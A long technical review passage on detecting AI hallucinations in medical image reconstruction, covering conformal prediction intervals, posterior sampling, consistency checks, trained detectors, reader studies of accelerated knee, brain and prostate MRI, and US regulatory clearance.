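*Conformal Prediction Masks* hides the unreliable parts of the image instead of showing per-pixel intervals, which are hard for readers to interpret. With high probability, the part left visible differs from the true image by less than a chosen amount. However, the reader can't see the hidden regions, which may include the one needed for the diagnosis.

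The mathematics does not require anyone to count pixels. The rule that Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam used works for any error score between 0 and 1 that cannot rise as the intervals widen:

(n/(n + 1)) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here R is the average score on n calibration scans. A tester could score a scan 1 if most of a marked lesion lies outside its intervals and 0 otherwise. The guarantee would then limit the share of lesions missed. A 1% limit requires at least 99 patients with lesions and no failures among them. To score false lesions, someone would first have to find them in the network's outputs.

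Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024), in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction*, calibrate the answer to a diagnostic question instead. They point out that the same pixel map can result whether only some of the possible images show a torn meniscus or all of them show the tear with different noise.

Wen and colleagues use a classifier that estimates the probability of a meniscus tear from a knee image. They compute an interval meant to contain the probability that the classifier would give for the fully sampled image. An interval from 0.2 to 0.9 would mean that the missing data could reverse the result, while one from 0.80 to 0.85 would mean that the missing data hardly matter. On fastMRI knee images at 8x acceleration, 95% intervals contained the fully sampled image's probability about 95% of the time. The intervals narrowed as the scanner collected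 more data. Intervals that adapt to the patient were narrower on average than fixed-width ones, but Wen and colleagues needed 32 reconstructions of each slice to compute them.

This interval is much closer to what a radiologist wants to know, but it covers the classifier's answer on the fully sampled image, not the patient's condition. If the classifier misses a tear in that image, an interval containing the wrong answer still counts as correct. Overall coverage can also hide failures on rare disease. If 5% of slices show a tear, the intervals could be wrong for all of them and still achieve 95% coverage. Testers should therefore report coverage separately for patients with the disease.

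The method needs fully sampled calibration images and a trained classifier for each diagnosis. With five diagnoses, separate 95% intervals might all be correct for as few as 75% of patients. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) addresses several targets together. *CUTE-MRI* (Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues, 2025) calibrates intervals for clinical measurements from knee and heart scans and uses their width to decide when to stop scanning.

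### Bounds for diffusion models

A diffusion model can generate many images from one measurement, but an interval based on their spread may contain the model's next image without containing the true image. *How to Trust Your Diffusion Model* (Teneggi, Tivnan and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate questions.

Answering the first question doesn't require reference scans. If the model generates enough images from one measurement, the interval between suitable percentiles of each pixel's values will contain the next generated value with a guaranteed probability. But a model that returns (5, 5) every time gets an interval of zero width, which always contains the next output but misses the lesion patient's true value of 9.

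The second question needs calibration against true images. The method adds a fixed amount to each side of the interval. Multiplying the interval's width by λ would not work for the model that always returns (5, 5), because that width is zero. The amount can differ between groups of pixels, and is chosen to keep the average interval short. In abdominal CT with 95% coverage, the average interval was 13.7% of the pixel range, compared with 15.1% when the same amount was used for all pixels.

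These bounds required 128 generated images per scan and 512 calibration scans. A version that predicted the bounds directly, without generating repeated images, had an interval width of about 11.3% on the same data, so the extra computation did not narrow the intervals, though it did provide the additional guarantee about the model's future outputs. The guarantee about the true image still covers only a share of the pixels, so a small lesion can still lie in the pixels it leaves out.

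### Why a new scanner can break the guarantee

Conformal prediction relies on calibration and test scans being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If nine calibration patients and one new patient are exchangeable, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the new patient's error exceeds all nine calibration errors is therefore at most one in ten, however the errors are distributed.

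A new scanner or a sicker group of patients breaks the exchangeability between calibration and test data that conformal prediction assumes. If errors are Gaussian and double on a new scanner while the predicted intervals stay the same, coverage falls from 90% to 59%. The network may predict wider intervals on the new data, but nothing guarantees that they will be wide enough.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested this on CAMELYON17, a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. Coverage met its target on test images from the same source as the calibration images, but not on images from a different source. It also missed the target when the researchers changed only the mix of diagnoses. Suppose coverage is 95% for healthy patients and 45% for patients with tumours. If 10% of patients have tumours, average coverage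 is 90%. At a cancer centre where half of them do, it falls to 70%, even though coverage within each group is unchanged.

That test involved classification, so its figures don't carry over to reconstruction. Angelopoulos, Giannakopoulos, Ye and their colleagues all calibrated and tested their MRI intervals on fastMRI data, which leaves open how much coverage the intervals would lose at a different hospital. Giannakopoulos and colleagues changed the sampling pattern at 6x after calibration. The predicted uncertainty rose along with the error, as it should, but they did not report whether the intervals still covered 90% of the pixels. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) adds that measured coverage can fall below its target even without a shift, especially when calibration data are scarce.

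*Segmentation-Guided CT Synthesis with Pixel-Wise Conformal Uncertainty Bounds* (Vallmanya Poch, Estievenart and colleagues, 2025) reports coverage for CT images generated for proton therapy from cone-beam CT, a lower-quality scan that clinics use to position patients for treatment. For a diffusion model that used only the cone-beam scan of the brain, intervals meant to cover 90% of the true values covered 57%. The paper doesn't explain the shortfall, and its results table repeats some values between rows, so the exact figure is uncertain. The shortfall occurred even though the test and calibration patients came from the same dataset, so a hospital should measure coverage even when it expects no shift.

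### Recalibrating at each site

The usual remedy for a shift is to collect new calibration scans at each site and recompute λ. The new scans must be fully sampled or otherwise provide a reference, which takes the scan time or radiation that the software was meant to save. They must also match the intended use, since λ depends on the network and the acceleration factor as well as the hospital.

As in tests against reference scans, the number of patients matters more than the number of slices. Vallmanya Poch and colleagues therefore treat only patients as exchangeable and correct the calibration for the number of patients. Under the rule used for the organ-level intervals, a 90% guarantee based on 512 patients requires 90.2% coverage on the calibration data. The required coverage rises to 92.3% with 39 patients and 99% with 10.

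Conformal correction can make the intervals much wider. In the pelvis data, with 39 calibration patients, it widened one U-Net's intervals from 0.06 to 0.07 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. In the pancreas data, with 10 patients, it widened them from 0.43 to 0.85, more than 40% of the scale. Coverage rose from 87% to 99%, but intervals that wide can hardly help a planner distinguish one tissue from another.

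Scans without references are much easier to collect. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses such unlabelled data to estimate how much a shift has reduced coverage and to restore some of the lost coverage. This can help if the shift is visible in the scans, for example as extra noise. But in the two-pixel world, every patient's reading is 10, whether the lesion affects one patient in 100 or one in five. Unlabelled scans from two hospitals with these rates would look identical, but an interval containing only the value 5 would be right for 99% of patients at the first hospital and 80% at the second.

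## Checking a patient's image when no reference exists

Calibrated intervals describe errors averaged over many pixels and patients, so they cannot show whether one spot on one patient's scan is real. Software can run other checks on that patient's data, some before the network produces an image and some afterwards. These checks need no reference scan, but they cannot recover information that the scanner never collected.

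### Comparing the scan with the training data

The easiest check happens before reconstruction. A scan's file header usually records the scanner model, the type of sequence and the patient's age, and software can compare these with the conditions the developer tested the network on. This would stop a network trained on adults from processing a child's brain scan. It would probably miss the metal clamps that caused a Philips product to produce false bone, because headers rarely mention earlier surgery. To catch those, software has to examine the scan itself and flag anything unlike the training scans, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. According to Iagaru and colleagues, general guarantees for such detection are still an open problem.

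Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scans would miss some hallucinations and reject some good images. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that generate stained microscope images. When the input images were corrupted, most outputs got only slightly worse, so a laboratory that rejected every unfamiliar input would lose many good images. The networks also hallucinated on ordinary inputs. In the two-pixel world, where every reading is 10, an input screen passes every patient, including the one whose lesion the network will erase.

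### Comparing the image with the measurements

Once the network has produced an image x̂, software can pass it through the forward model and compare the result with the real measurements. The image passes this data-consistency check if

‖y − Ax̂‖ < ε

where ε is again the largest plausible noise. In the two-pixel example, (8, 4) fails because its pixels add up to 12 instead of 10. The image (9, 1) passes whether or not the patient has the lesion, as does any invention that lies entirely in the null space.

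Kim and colleagues measured this on the artificial hallucinations in their HalluGen dataset. The table gives the mean squared error inside the altered patches.

| Image | Mismatch with the measurement | Error in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Hallucination made to contradict the measurement | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Hallucination made to fit the measurement | 0.003 | 0.041 |

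The hallucinated patches in the last row fitted the measurement better than the ordinary reconstructions, although their image error was nearly twice as large. A consistency check would therefore have ranked them above the more accurate patches.

The check also loses power when software reduces the mismatch to a single number. With 100,000 measurements and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each, noise alone produces a total squared mismatch of about 100,000σ², with a standard deviation of about 450σ² from scan to scan. To stand out by three standard deviations, a false structure has to add about 1,350σ², which means changing the measurements by about 37σ overall. If someone already suspects a particular structure, they can compute the pattern it would leave in the measurements and look only for that, in which case a change of about 3σ is enough.

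This check is impossible or uninformative for many products. Enhancement software and synthetic CT generators have no suitable raw data for it, and an unrolled network should pass whether or not its image contains false detail, because it has data-consistency steps. A pass is most informative for a network without those steps, such as a plain U-Net, because any false detail must then be confined to what the scanner measured poorly or not at all.

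### Generating many images from one scan

If the measurements allow several different images, software can generate a sample of them and map where they disagree. The distribution of possible images given the measurements is the posterior, and drawing images from it is posterior sampling. Diffusion posterior sampling, which Kim and colleagues used for their ordinary reconstructions, starts from noise and repeats this step:

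xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ, t) − λₜ∇‖y − A(x̂₀)‖² + σₜξ

Here xₜ is the current noisy image, μ(xₜ, t) is the network's slightly less noisy version of it, and x̂₀ is the network's current estimate of the finished image. The middle term, with strength λₜ, moves the image towards agreement with the measurements. The last term adds random noise ξ, so each run ends in a different image. Because x̂₀ is an estimate, the finished images follow the posterior only approximately.

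The standard deviation between runs gives a map of where they disagree. If one training patient in ten has a particular lesion, 20 runs of an ideal model have an 88% chance of showing it at least once. If only one in 100 has it, the chance is 18%, so a patient with a rare lesion usually gets 20 healthy images and a blank map.

The amount of disagreement also has to match the real error. Fischer and colleagues tested this with a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a scan and a set of random numbers into an image much faster than a diffusion model. They generated 20 images from each accelerated scan and had a segmentation program outline the anatomy in each. From the outlines they computed the volume of the cartilage behind the kneecap, or the share of blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat.

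If the errors areGaussian, an interval of one standard deviation on either side of the average should contain the true value 68% of the time. Fischer and colleagues' uncalibrated intervals contained it in only 17.6% of knee cases and 20.0% of heart cases, which suggests that the real errors were roughly four times as large as the intervals implied. The segmentation program may account for some of that gap, because it could make the same mistake on all 20 images.

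Conformal calibration raised the coverage to 61.1% and 85.7%, still short of the 90% target. Fischer and colleagues suspect a shift between the calibration and test data, but two features of their design could also explain the shortfall. First, they calibrated the heart intervals on only five patients. Under their formula, a 90% guarantee would require the sixth-smallest of five errors, which doesn't exist, and the largest of five can support a guarantee of only 83%. Second, they measured coverage at the point where an automatic rule ended the scan because the interval had become narrow. The conformal guarantee applies to all scans at a given acceleration factor, not to those selected for narrow intervals.

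### Errors that every sample repeats

Xia and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on language models to explain what sampling can detect. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one.

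To detect this, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris form one group, so H = 0. Five answers naming Paris and five naming Lyon give H = 0.69. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, this semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on the exact wording. Its blind spot is any error that the model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception repeats it in all ten answers, and the entropy is zero.

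For scans, a pixel-by-pixel disagreement map resembles the entropy of the wording, because harmless differences in texture add to it. Grouping the images by whether they show a lesion is closer to what a doctor wants to know. If seven of ten images show the lesion, the entropy is 0.61, near the maximum of 0.69 for two groups, and the lesion is suspect. If all ten show it, the entropy is zero. But a network trained only on patients with lesions also returns the lesion image, (9, 1), on every run, so agreement between samples is evidence that the lesion is real only if the prior is right.

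Oh and colleagues warn that separately trained networks may also "hallucinate alike", and they compared disagreement between such networks with a check of a single network's internal workings.

### Measuring distance from safe examples inside the network

Oh and colleagues' method, the neural hallucination precursor, uses the numbers that a network computes in one of its internal layers while it generates an image. It needs some examples with reference images to set up, but none in use:

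1. Run the network on the examples and discard those with the worst outputs. Discarding 75% usually worked best.
2. For each remaining example, average the layer's values over the image to get a list of numbers. These lists form a bank of safe examples.
3. Compute the same list for a new image and scale it to a standard length. Measure its distance to the k-th closest entry in the bank, also scaled.
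4. Multiply the distance by a power of the list's original length, and flag the image if the result is large.

A search over held-out examples picks the layer, the discarded share, k and the power separately for each network. The distance calculation adds almost no running time.

To score a detector, the researchers rejected the most suspicious images first and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved. Rejecting images at random scores 0%, and rejecting them in order of true error scores 100%. The results are averages over seven staining tasks and 140 trained networks.

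| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| The GAN's own discriminator | −0.7% |
| Disagreement between 4 networks | 13.3% |
| Disagreement between 10 networks | 42.4% |
| Feature distance without discarding bad examples | 40.1% |
| Feature distance, full method | 52.4% |

The discriminator did no better than chance, as expected, because it cannot distinguish a realistic hallucination from a real image. Discarding bad examples mattered a great deal, since the bank would otherwise include hallucinations as examples of safe output.

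However, Oh and colleagues defined the true error in this test as a mixture of PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which all performed near chance on the HalluGen images. The 52.4% therefore measures how well the method predicts low similarity to the reference, and ordinary blur accounts for some of that low similarity. For one task, they also defined the error with networks trained on pathology images. With this definition, feature distance scored 33.4%, slightly below the 35.2% for disagreement between ten networks.

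A pathologist also compared images from the best-scoring 10% with images from the worst-scoring 10%. In 22 trials, the pathologist agreed with the method nine more times than they disagreed, with ties counted as neither. This is moderate support for the method, but it comes from one reader on the easiest comparison, since the middle 80% of images were left out.

Networks with better average quality often had failures that were harder to detect, so a hospital that upgrades its network can't assume its detector still works. Xia and colleagues add that the distances depend on the network's architecture, which makes them unsuitable for comparing products. Like an uncertainty map, the distance is the same for two patients with identical measurements, even if only one has a lesion.

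### Replacing a doubtful detail

A radiologist may want to question one finding rather than the whole image. Iagaru and colleagues propose a manual test for scanners with a known linear forward model:

1. Check that the network's image looks realistic and agrees with the measurements.
2. Mark the region with the doubtful finding and choose a replacement from another scan, such as normal tissue.
3. Compute the change that would turn the region into the replacement, and keep only the part of the change that lies in the null space.
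4. Add that part to the image, blend the edges and look at the result.

If the edited image is realistic and the finding is gone, the measurements fit both versions, so the finding could be false. If the finding is still there, or the edited image no longer looks like anatomy, Iagaru and colleagues conclude that the network did not invent the finding. Pasting a lesion into a normal-looking region also tests whether the network could have missed one.

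The reassuring result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on which region the radiologist marks and which healthy replacement is used. For example, the image might be (9, 1) and the healthy replacement (5, 5). If the radiologist marks both pixels, the change is (−4, 4), which lies entirely in the null space, and the edited image is (5, 5). The test correctly shows that the lesion could be false. If the radiologist marks only the bright pixel, the change is (−4, 0), and its null-space part is (−2, 2). The edited image is then (7, 3), which matches no patient, so the test wrongly indicates that the lesion is real. A successful edit is strong evidence that the data do not settle whether a finding is real, but a failed edit rules out only that particular edit.

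Using the exact null space causes a similar mistake. With the weak second detector from the earlier example, every change to the image alters at least one noiseless reading, so step 3 discards the whole edit and the lesion appears trustworthy. But the lesion changes the reading by only 0.08, less than the noise of 0.1. Testers should therefore also keep changes that the scanner barely measures.

In the last step, a person judges by eye whether the edited image is realistic, and the outcome of the test depends on that judgement. Iagaru and colleagues could not say whether their edited image was realistic after they pasted a mass into a brain scan. The work also takes time, so it is better suited to findings that would change a patient's treatment than to routine screening.

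### Detectors trained on failures

A trained detector learns from examples of good and bad images. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*, built one called AQuA to check H&E images that a network generates from images of unstained tissue. A second network translates the H&E image back into an image of unstained tissue. The two networks alternate to produce a series of images, which AQuA classifies as acceptable or not. It correctly classified 99.8% of about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% of about 2,400 lung images.

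AQuA also rejected all 61 kidney images from poorly trained networks in a comparison with three pathologists. The pathologists accepted some of these images when they could not see the real stain. AQuA detected the output of an overfitted network as well, a type of failure it had not been trained on.

These figures depend on an unusual definition of a bad image. Huang and colleagues stopped training some networks early, then labelled every image from those networks as bad and every image from fully trained networks as good. Oh and colleagues object that well-trained networks hallucinate too. If a good network had drawn a false cell nucleus, accepting the image would have counted as correct. The 99.8% therefore shows that AQuA can recognise images from a badly trained network, which a laboratory should not be using, but not how often it catches an occasional false structure from a good one.

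Kim and colleagues instead trained a detector on HalluGen's artificial errors, so they knew what was false in each training image. The detector takes the restored image and the measurement as input. Its AUC was 0.91 for hallucinations that contradict the measurement and 0.77 for those that fit it. On real outputs from three restoration networks not used in its training, the AUC fell to 0.73, which means that given one example with a hallucination and one without, it would rank them in the wrong order about one time in four. The 0.73 is itself uncertain, because people labelled the real hallucinations by hand and experts agree poorly on such labels.

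Detectors of language-model errors have the same weakness. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a detector trained on labelled answers did worse when the new questions came from a different dataset. Xia and colleagues know of no dataset with labelled hallucinations in nuclear medicine, so developers lack even the data to train such a detector for PET and SPECT.

### How many flags are false alarms

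Before a hospital decides how to respond to flags, it needs to know how many of them will be wrong. As a hypothetical example, let one image in 100 contain a hallucination that matters. The check flags 80% of those images (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the others (its specificity). For 10,000 images, this gives:

| | Hallucination | No hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
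| Passed | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, or about one in seven. An image that passes has a 0.2% chance of containing a hallucination, down from 1% before the check. If hallucinations were one-tenth as common, about one flag in 63 would be correct.

Requiring two such checks to agree would leave 64 correct flags and about 25 false ones, but would miss 36 hallucinations instead of 20. This assumes that the checks make independent mistakes, which is doubtful because the same null-space error can pass several of them.

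The false-alarm rate also grows with the number of images per patient. If a detector wrongly flags 0.2% of good images and a tissue slide consists of 1,000 images, 86% of flawless slides will get at least one flag, again assuming independence.

### Responding to a flag

Because only one flag in seven is correct, the usual response to a flag has to take little effort. The easiest is to show the radiologist a conventional reconstruction of the same raw data, which takes no extra scanner time. If the suspicious structure is visible there too, the network probably did not fabricate it. If it is missing, the network may have fabricated it, or noise in the conventional image may be obscuring it. The hospital must keep the raw data for this, at least until someone has read the scan. For software that enhances finished images, the equivalent is to show the radiologist the image from before enhancement.

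Another sequence from the same examination can also help, preferably one that did not go through the same network. This helped with the two Deep Resolve Boost patients whose images showed false signals in the temporal lobes.

The scanner can also collect more data while the patient is still inside. Fischer and colleagues designed CUTE-MRI to decide automatically whether more is needed. It begins with very little data, at an acceleration factor of 32, and computes a calibrated interval for the cartilage volume or the heart's pumping function. If the interval is too wide, the scanner collects more data, lowering the factor in steps to as little as 4. The calculation takes less than 4.5 seconds for a whole knee, which is fast enough to run during an examination, but so far they have only simulated the process with stored scans.

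| Scan | Intervals | Average factor at stopping | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | Uncalibrated | 32x | 0.91 cm³ |
| Knee | Calibrated | 4.35x | 0.42 cm³ |
| Heart | Uncalibrated | 13.2x | 16.5% |
| Heart | Calibrated | 8.3x | 5.9% |

Calibration prevented the system from stopping too soon, but it left almost no time to save in the knee scans. The possible factors were 4, 8, 12 and so on, so an average of 4.35 means that at most about 9% of the scans stopped before the last step. The heart scans leave more room for savings. The rule responds to only one measurement, so a false lesion elsewhere in the knee would not extend the scan unless it affected the cartilage outline. Giannakopoulos and colleagues describe their pixel-by-pixel intervals as a step towards similar adaptive scans, which could in principle respond to uncertainty anywhere in the image.

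The last option is to withhold the network's image. This is safest when the image has no measurements of its own to fall back on, which is why the Zurich radiotherapy department replaces a failed synthetic CT with a real one. Virtual staining leaves the tissue intact, so a laboratory can still apply the chemical stain. Both fallbacks are procedures that the software was meant to replace, so the hospital has to keep the equipment and staff for them.

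## Reader studies, regulatory clearance and monitoring in use

A hospital that buys reconstruction software relies mostly on evidence that others gathered before the sale, including published studies in which radiologists read the product's images and a regulator's decision to allow it onto the market. This evidence works well for identifying products that are generally poor, but it is much less likely to identify one that occasionally produces a believable false lesion.

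### What a reader study can detect

The simplest studies ask radiologists to rate images or say which of two they prefer. Ratings pick up noise, blur and obvious artifacts, but the Deep Resolve Boost scans received high ratings even though most sequences contained new artifacts.

An interchangeability study tests whether switching to the new images changes diagnoses more than ordinary disagreement between radiologists does. Suppose two radiologists read the same conventional knee scans and disagree about a torn meniscus in 15% of patients. If one of them reads the network's images instead and they now disagree in 16%, the switch has increased disagreement by one percentage point. Researchers call the images interchangeable if the increase is very likely to be below a margin chosen in advance, for example five points. A network that produced a false tear in one patient in 50 would add at most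 two points, so it could pass. The design also compares the two types of image only with each other, so it cannot show which is right when they differ.

In a multi-reader diagnostic study, several radiologists score the same patients for the likelihood of a disease, and researchers check the scores against biopsy, surgery or follow-up. They usually summarize the results with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A lesion invented by the generative model can count as an error in such a study, because a biopsy finds nothing there.

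The choice of reference standard affects which errors a study can detect. *Clinical implementation of sixfold accelerated deep learning superresolution* compared fast knee MRI with arthroscopy, in which a surgeon views the inside of the joint with a camera and can see whether a tear on the scan exists. But the study included only patients who had surgery, and patients are less likely to have surgery if the network erased their tear, so the study can miss these errors.

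Even with a good reference, readers score only the disease under study. A radiologist rating the prostate for cancer has nowhere to record a false lesion in the hip bone. Kc and colleagues doubt that multi-reader studies can characterise hallucinations, because each study tests one specific task and hallucinations are variable and often unpredictable.

### Knee and brain scans at fourfold acceleration

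Some of the best evidence for learned reconstruction comes from Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI*. They scanned 170 patients twice, first with a conventional protocol and then with a faster one that used a neural network for reconstruction. Six radiologists scored each examination for meniscal and ligament tears and for abnormal cartilage and bone marrow. The two sets of images were diagnostically equivalent, and the readers rated the network's images higher for quality.

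These scans were accelerated during acquisition, so the result does not depend on deleting data afterwards. If the network had damaged the diagnosis in one knee in ten, about 17 patients would have been affected, and six readers would probably have noticed a difference. But the conventional protocol was also accelerated, so the time saved was a little less than half, and an error common to both protocols would not show up.

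*Feasibility of an accelerated 2D-multi-contrast knee MRI protocol using deep-learning image reconstruction* reached a similar result in 60 participants. Its three radiologists found no difference in the detection of fractures or bone marrow oedema.

For the brain, the figures that researchers often quote come from Radmanesh and colleagues. They asked radiologists whether images from 69 scans were good enough for general diagnosis, and separately whether they were good enough for screening. All 69 were good enough for general diagnosis at an acceleration factor of up to 4. Giannakopoulos and colleagues give the study's full series for T2-weighted images:

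| Acceleration | Images fit for general diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 4x | 100% |
| 6x | 97% |
| 8x | 62% |
| 10x | 17% |
| 12x | 3% |

The steep fall between 6x and 10x suggests that a small increase in speed can greatly reduce image quality, which is useful for a hospital to know when choosing a protocol. But how much acceleration is acceptable depends heavily on the scan's purpose. Radiologists accepted 65 of the 69 scans (94%) for screening at 14x, although almost no T2 image was fit for general diagnosis at a lower factor.

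These are the percentages of images that looked adequate, so 100% at 4x does not mean that every image was correct. Finding no failures in 69 scans is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%, by the rule of three.

### Prostate scans that looked better and may have been read worse

van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, used a stronger design. They took T2-weighted scans of 120 patients, 25 of whom had clinically significant cancer confirmed by biopsy, and simulated scans three and six times faster. Eight radiologists, each with more than 1,000 prostate scans behind them, read the images in sessions four weeks apart. They scored the T2 images first, then scored the case again with diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water moves through tissue and which the researchers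 had not accelerated.

| Measure | Full scan | 3x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, T2 images alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUC, with diffusion images | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity, T2 images alone | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Specificity, T2 images alone | 49% | 51% | 47% |
| Sharpness, out of 4 | 2.85 | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| Overall quality, out of 4 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |

The accelerated images scored slightly higher for quality than the full scans, but readers were less accurate on the accelerated T2 images. At 6x acceleration, they ranked a pair of patients wrongly 20% of the time, compared with 14% for the full scan. Agreement between readers also fell in all three patient groups.

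The study by van Lohuizen and colleagues does not show that images at sixfold acceleration are equivalent, so their conclusion that detection was preserved is too strong. The fall in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The paper gives the loss as 0.04, although its average AUCs differ by 0.06. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12, so the study cannot exclude a loss of 0.12.

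The comparison may also have been unfair to the network. Of the 95 patients without significant cancer, 71 had no biopsy and counted as negative because a radiologist had found nothing suspicious on the full scan. Readers who see the same full scan are likely to agree with that radiologist, which raises the full scan's AUC. However, the full scans lacked the manufacturer's usual processing, which may have favoured the network by lowering their quality marks.

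The acceleration factors overstate the undersampling because they also count dropped repeat recordings. The scanner recorded every image three times and averaged the results. The 3x version kept one recording, which raises the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, but skips no more of k-space than the full scan. The 6x version also halved the number of k-space lines. Since the full scan already skipped about every second line, the 6x version kept roughly a quarter of them, much like a 4x scan in the fastMRI contests. The possible loss of accuracy therefore appeared at a level of undersampling that other studies describe as safe, although with more noise.

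An earlier paper from the same group, *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI* (2024), also found that a network could improve the appearance of images without clearly improving diagnosis. In data from 1,535 patients at 4x acceleration, the network raised SSIM from 0.68 to 0.78, but a cancer-detection program did about equally well with and without it, scoring 1.33 and 1.29 with overlapping confidence intervals.

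### What the prostate studies add up to

In *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 33 studies published up to March 2025. They wanted to combine the diagnostic results, but only one study gave enough detail to calculate an effect, so they could combine only the image quality ratings.

Eight studies were suitable for the main analysis. Learned reconstruction improved ratings by an average of 0.49 standard deviations for T2 images (95% interval −0.39 to 1.39) and 0.67 for diffusion images (−0.41 to 1.74), but neither result was statistically significant. Results varied widely between studies, and almost none of that variation looked like chance. The pattern of results also suggested that unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished.

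The review's findings on diagnosis are mostly reassuring. Most of the 13 studies that examined PI-RADS, the standard five-point scale of suspicion for prostate cancer, found good agreement between learned and conventional images. In one study of 77 men, a protocol of 3 minutes 28 seconds had diagnostic performance comparable to that of a standard protocol of 25 minutes 45 seconds, although the short protocol also left out some sequences.

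There were exceptions. In one study, readers became worse at detecting cancer that had spread beyond the prostate. Cancer-detection software trained on conventional images did worse on learned ones. In another study, 6% of patients received a different PI-RADS score. This shows that the images differed in a way that matters, but it doesn't show which score was right.

### How rare an error these trials could have caught

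A trial can reveal a hallucination only if it includes a patient whose image contains one. The table shows how likely that is if the software makes a serious error in one patient in 100 or one in 1,000.

| Study | Patients | Chance of at least one error at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee (Johnson and colleagues) | 170 | 82% | 16% |
| Prostate (van Lohuizen and colleagues) | 120 | 70% | 11% |
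| Brain (Radmanesh and colleagues) | 69 | 50% | 7% |
| Median T2 study in the prostate review (Ursprung and colleagues) | 46 | 37% | 4% |

Errors on rare lesions are even harder to detect. If one patient in 100 has a certain lesion and the network erases it a tenth of the time, the error affects one patient in 1,000, and even the knee trial would probably include no example.

A multi-vendor study can include few patients per scanner, even when the total is larger. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Highly accelerated knee magnetic resonance imaging using deep neural network (DNN)–based reconstruction*, divided 45 people among three scanners, with 15 on each. An error that affected one in ten patients on only one of the scanners would have a 21% chance of never occurring in the study.

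An error in one patient's image can change the overall result too little to detect. The prostate study compared 25 patients who had cancer with 95 who did not, which makes 2,375 pairs of one patient with cancer and one without. If the network fabricated a lesion that moved a patient without cancer from the lowest score to the highest, 25 pairs would change order and the AUC would fall by about 0.01. If it erased a cancer, the AUC would fall by at most 0.04. Both changes are well inside the study's margin of error.

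Invented lesions would have been especially hard to spot in that study, because the readers already raised suspicion in roughly 48 of the 95 patients without significant cancer (a specificity of 49%). Two or three more false alarms would look like ordinary variation unless someone compared each suspicious spot with the full scan.

### How US clearance works

Much of this software reaches the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a product already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

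A 510(k) clearance rests on equivalence to a predicate device. If nobody tested the predicate for false structure, equivalence to it is no evidence that the new product avoids the problem. Clearance therefore shouldn't reassure a hospital on this point unless the supporting tests covered it.

Manufacturers and regulators commonly evaluate imaging systems with phantoms, test objects whose contents are known exactly. Many are uniform blocks that contain disks, wires or bar patterns. Engineers measure resolution, noise and contrast from images of the phantoms. These measurements work well for a linear system, because its response to simple objects predicts its response to complicated ones. If a linear scanner blurs a thin wire by 1 mm, it also blurs a blood vessel by 1 mm.

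A neural network is not linear, so it can erase a faint lesion even if it perfectly reproduces a bright disk of the same size. It can also add a false fold to a brain image even if it adds nothing to an image of a uniform block. Kc and colleagues conclude that phantom tests do not show how a network will hallucinate on patient images.

Reader studies provide evidence from real patients, which is much better than evidence from a phantom, but they have the limits of size and design described above. Giannakopoulos and colleagues write that interchangeability studies at fourfold acceleration led the FDA to clear networks of this kind.

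Clearance also doesn't guarantee that radiologists can check the product. Haller and colleagues explain that scanner manufacturers often amend the clearance of the whole MRI system, and the new sequence may then replace the old one. Users may have no access to the data that went into the network. Haller and colleagues warn that the law might still hold radiologists responsible for judging the software's output, although nobody has explained how to do this without a conventional image.

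AI acceleration can also affect other cleared software. Most programs that measure brain volume or find lesions were cleared on the basis of conventional scans. In one study that Haller and colleagues cite, AI acceleration lowered the measured brain volume of patients with multiple sclerosis by 0.9% and raised the measured volume of the thalamus by 4%. A healthy brain loses about 1% of its volume a year, so switching to AI acceleration between two visits could look like almost a year of shrinkage.

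### The FDA's draft guidance and planned updates

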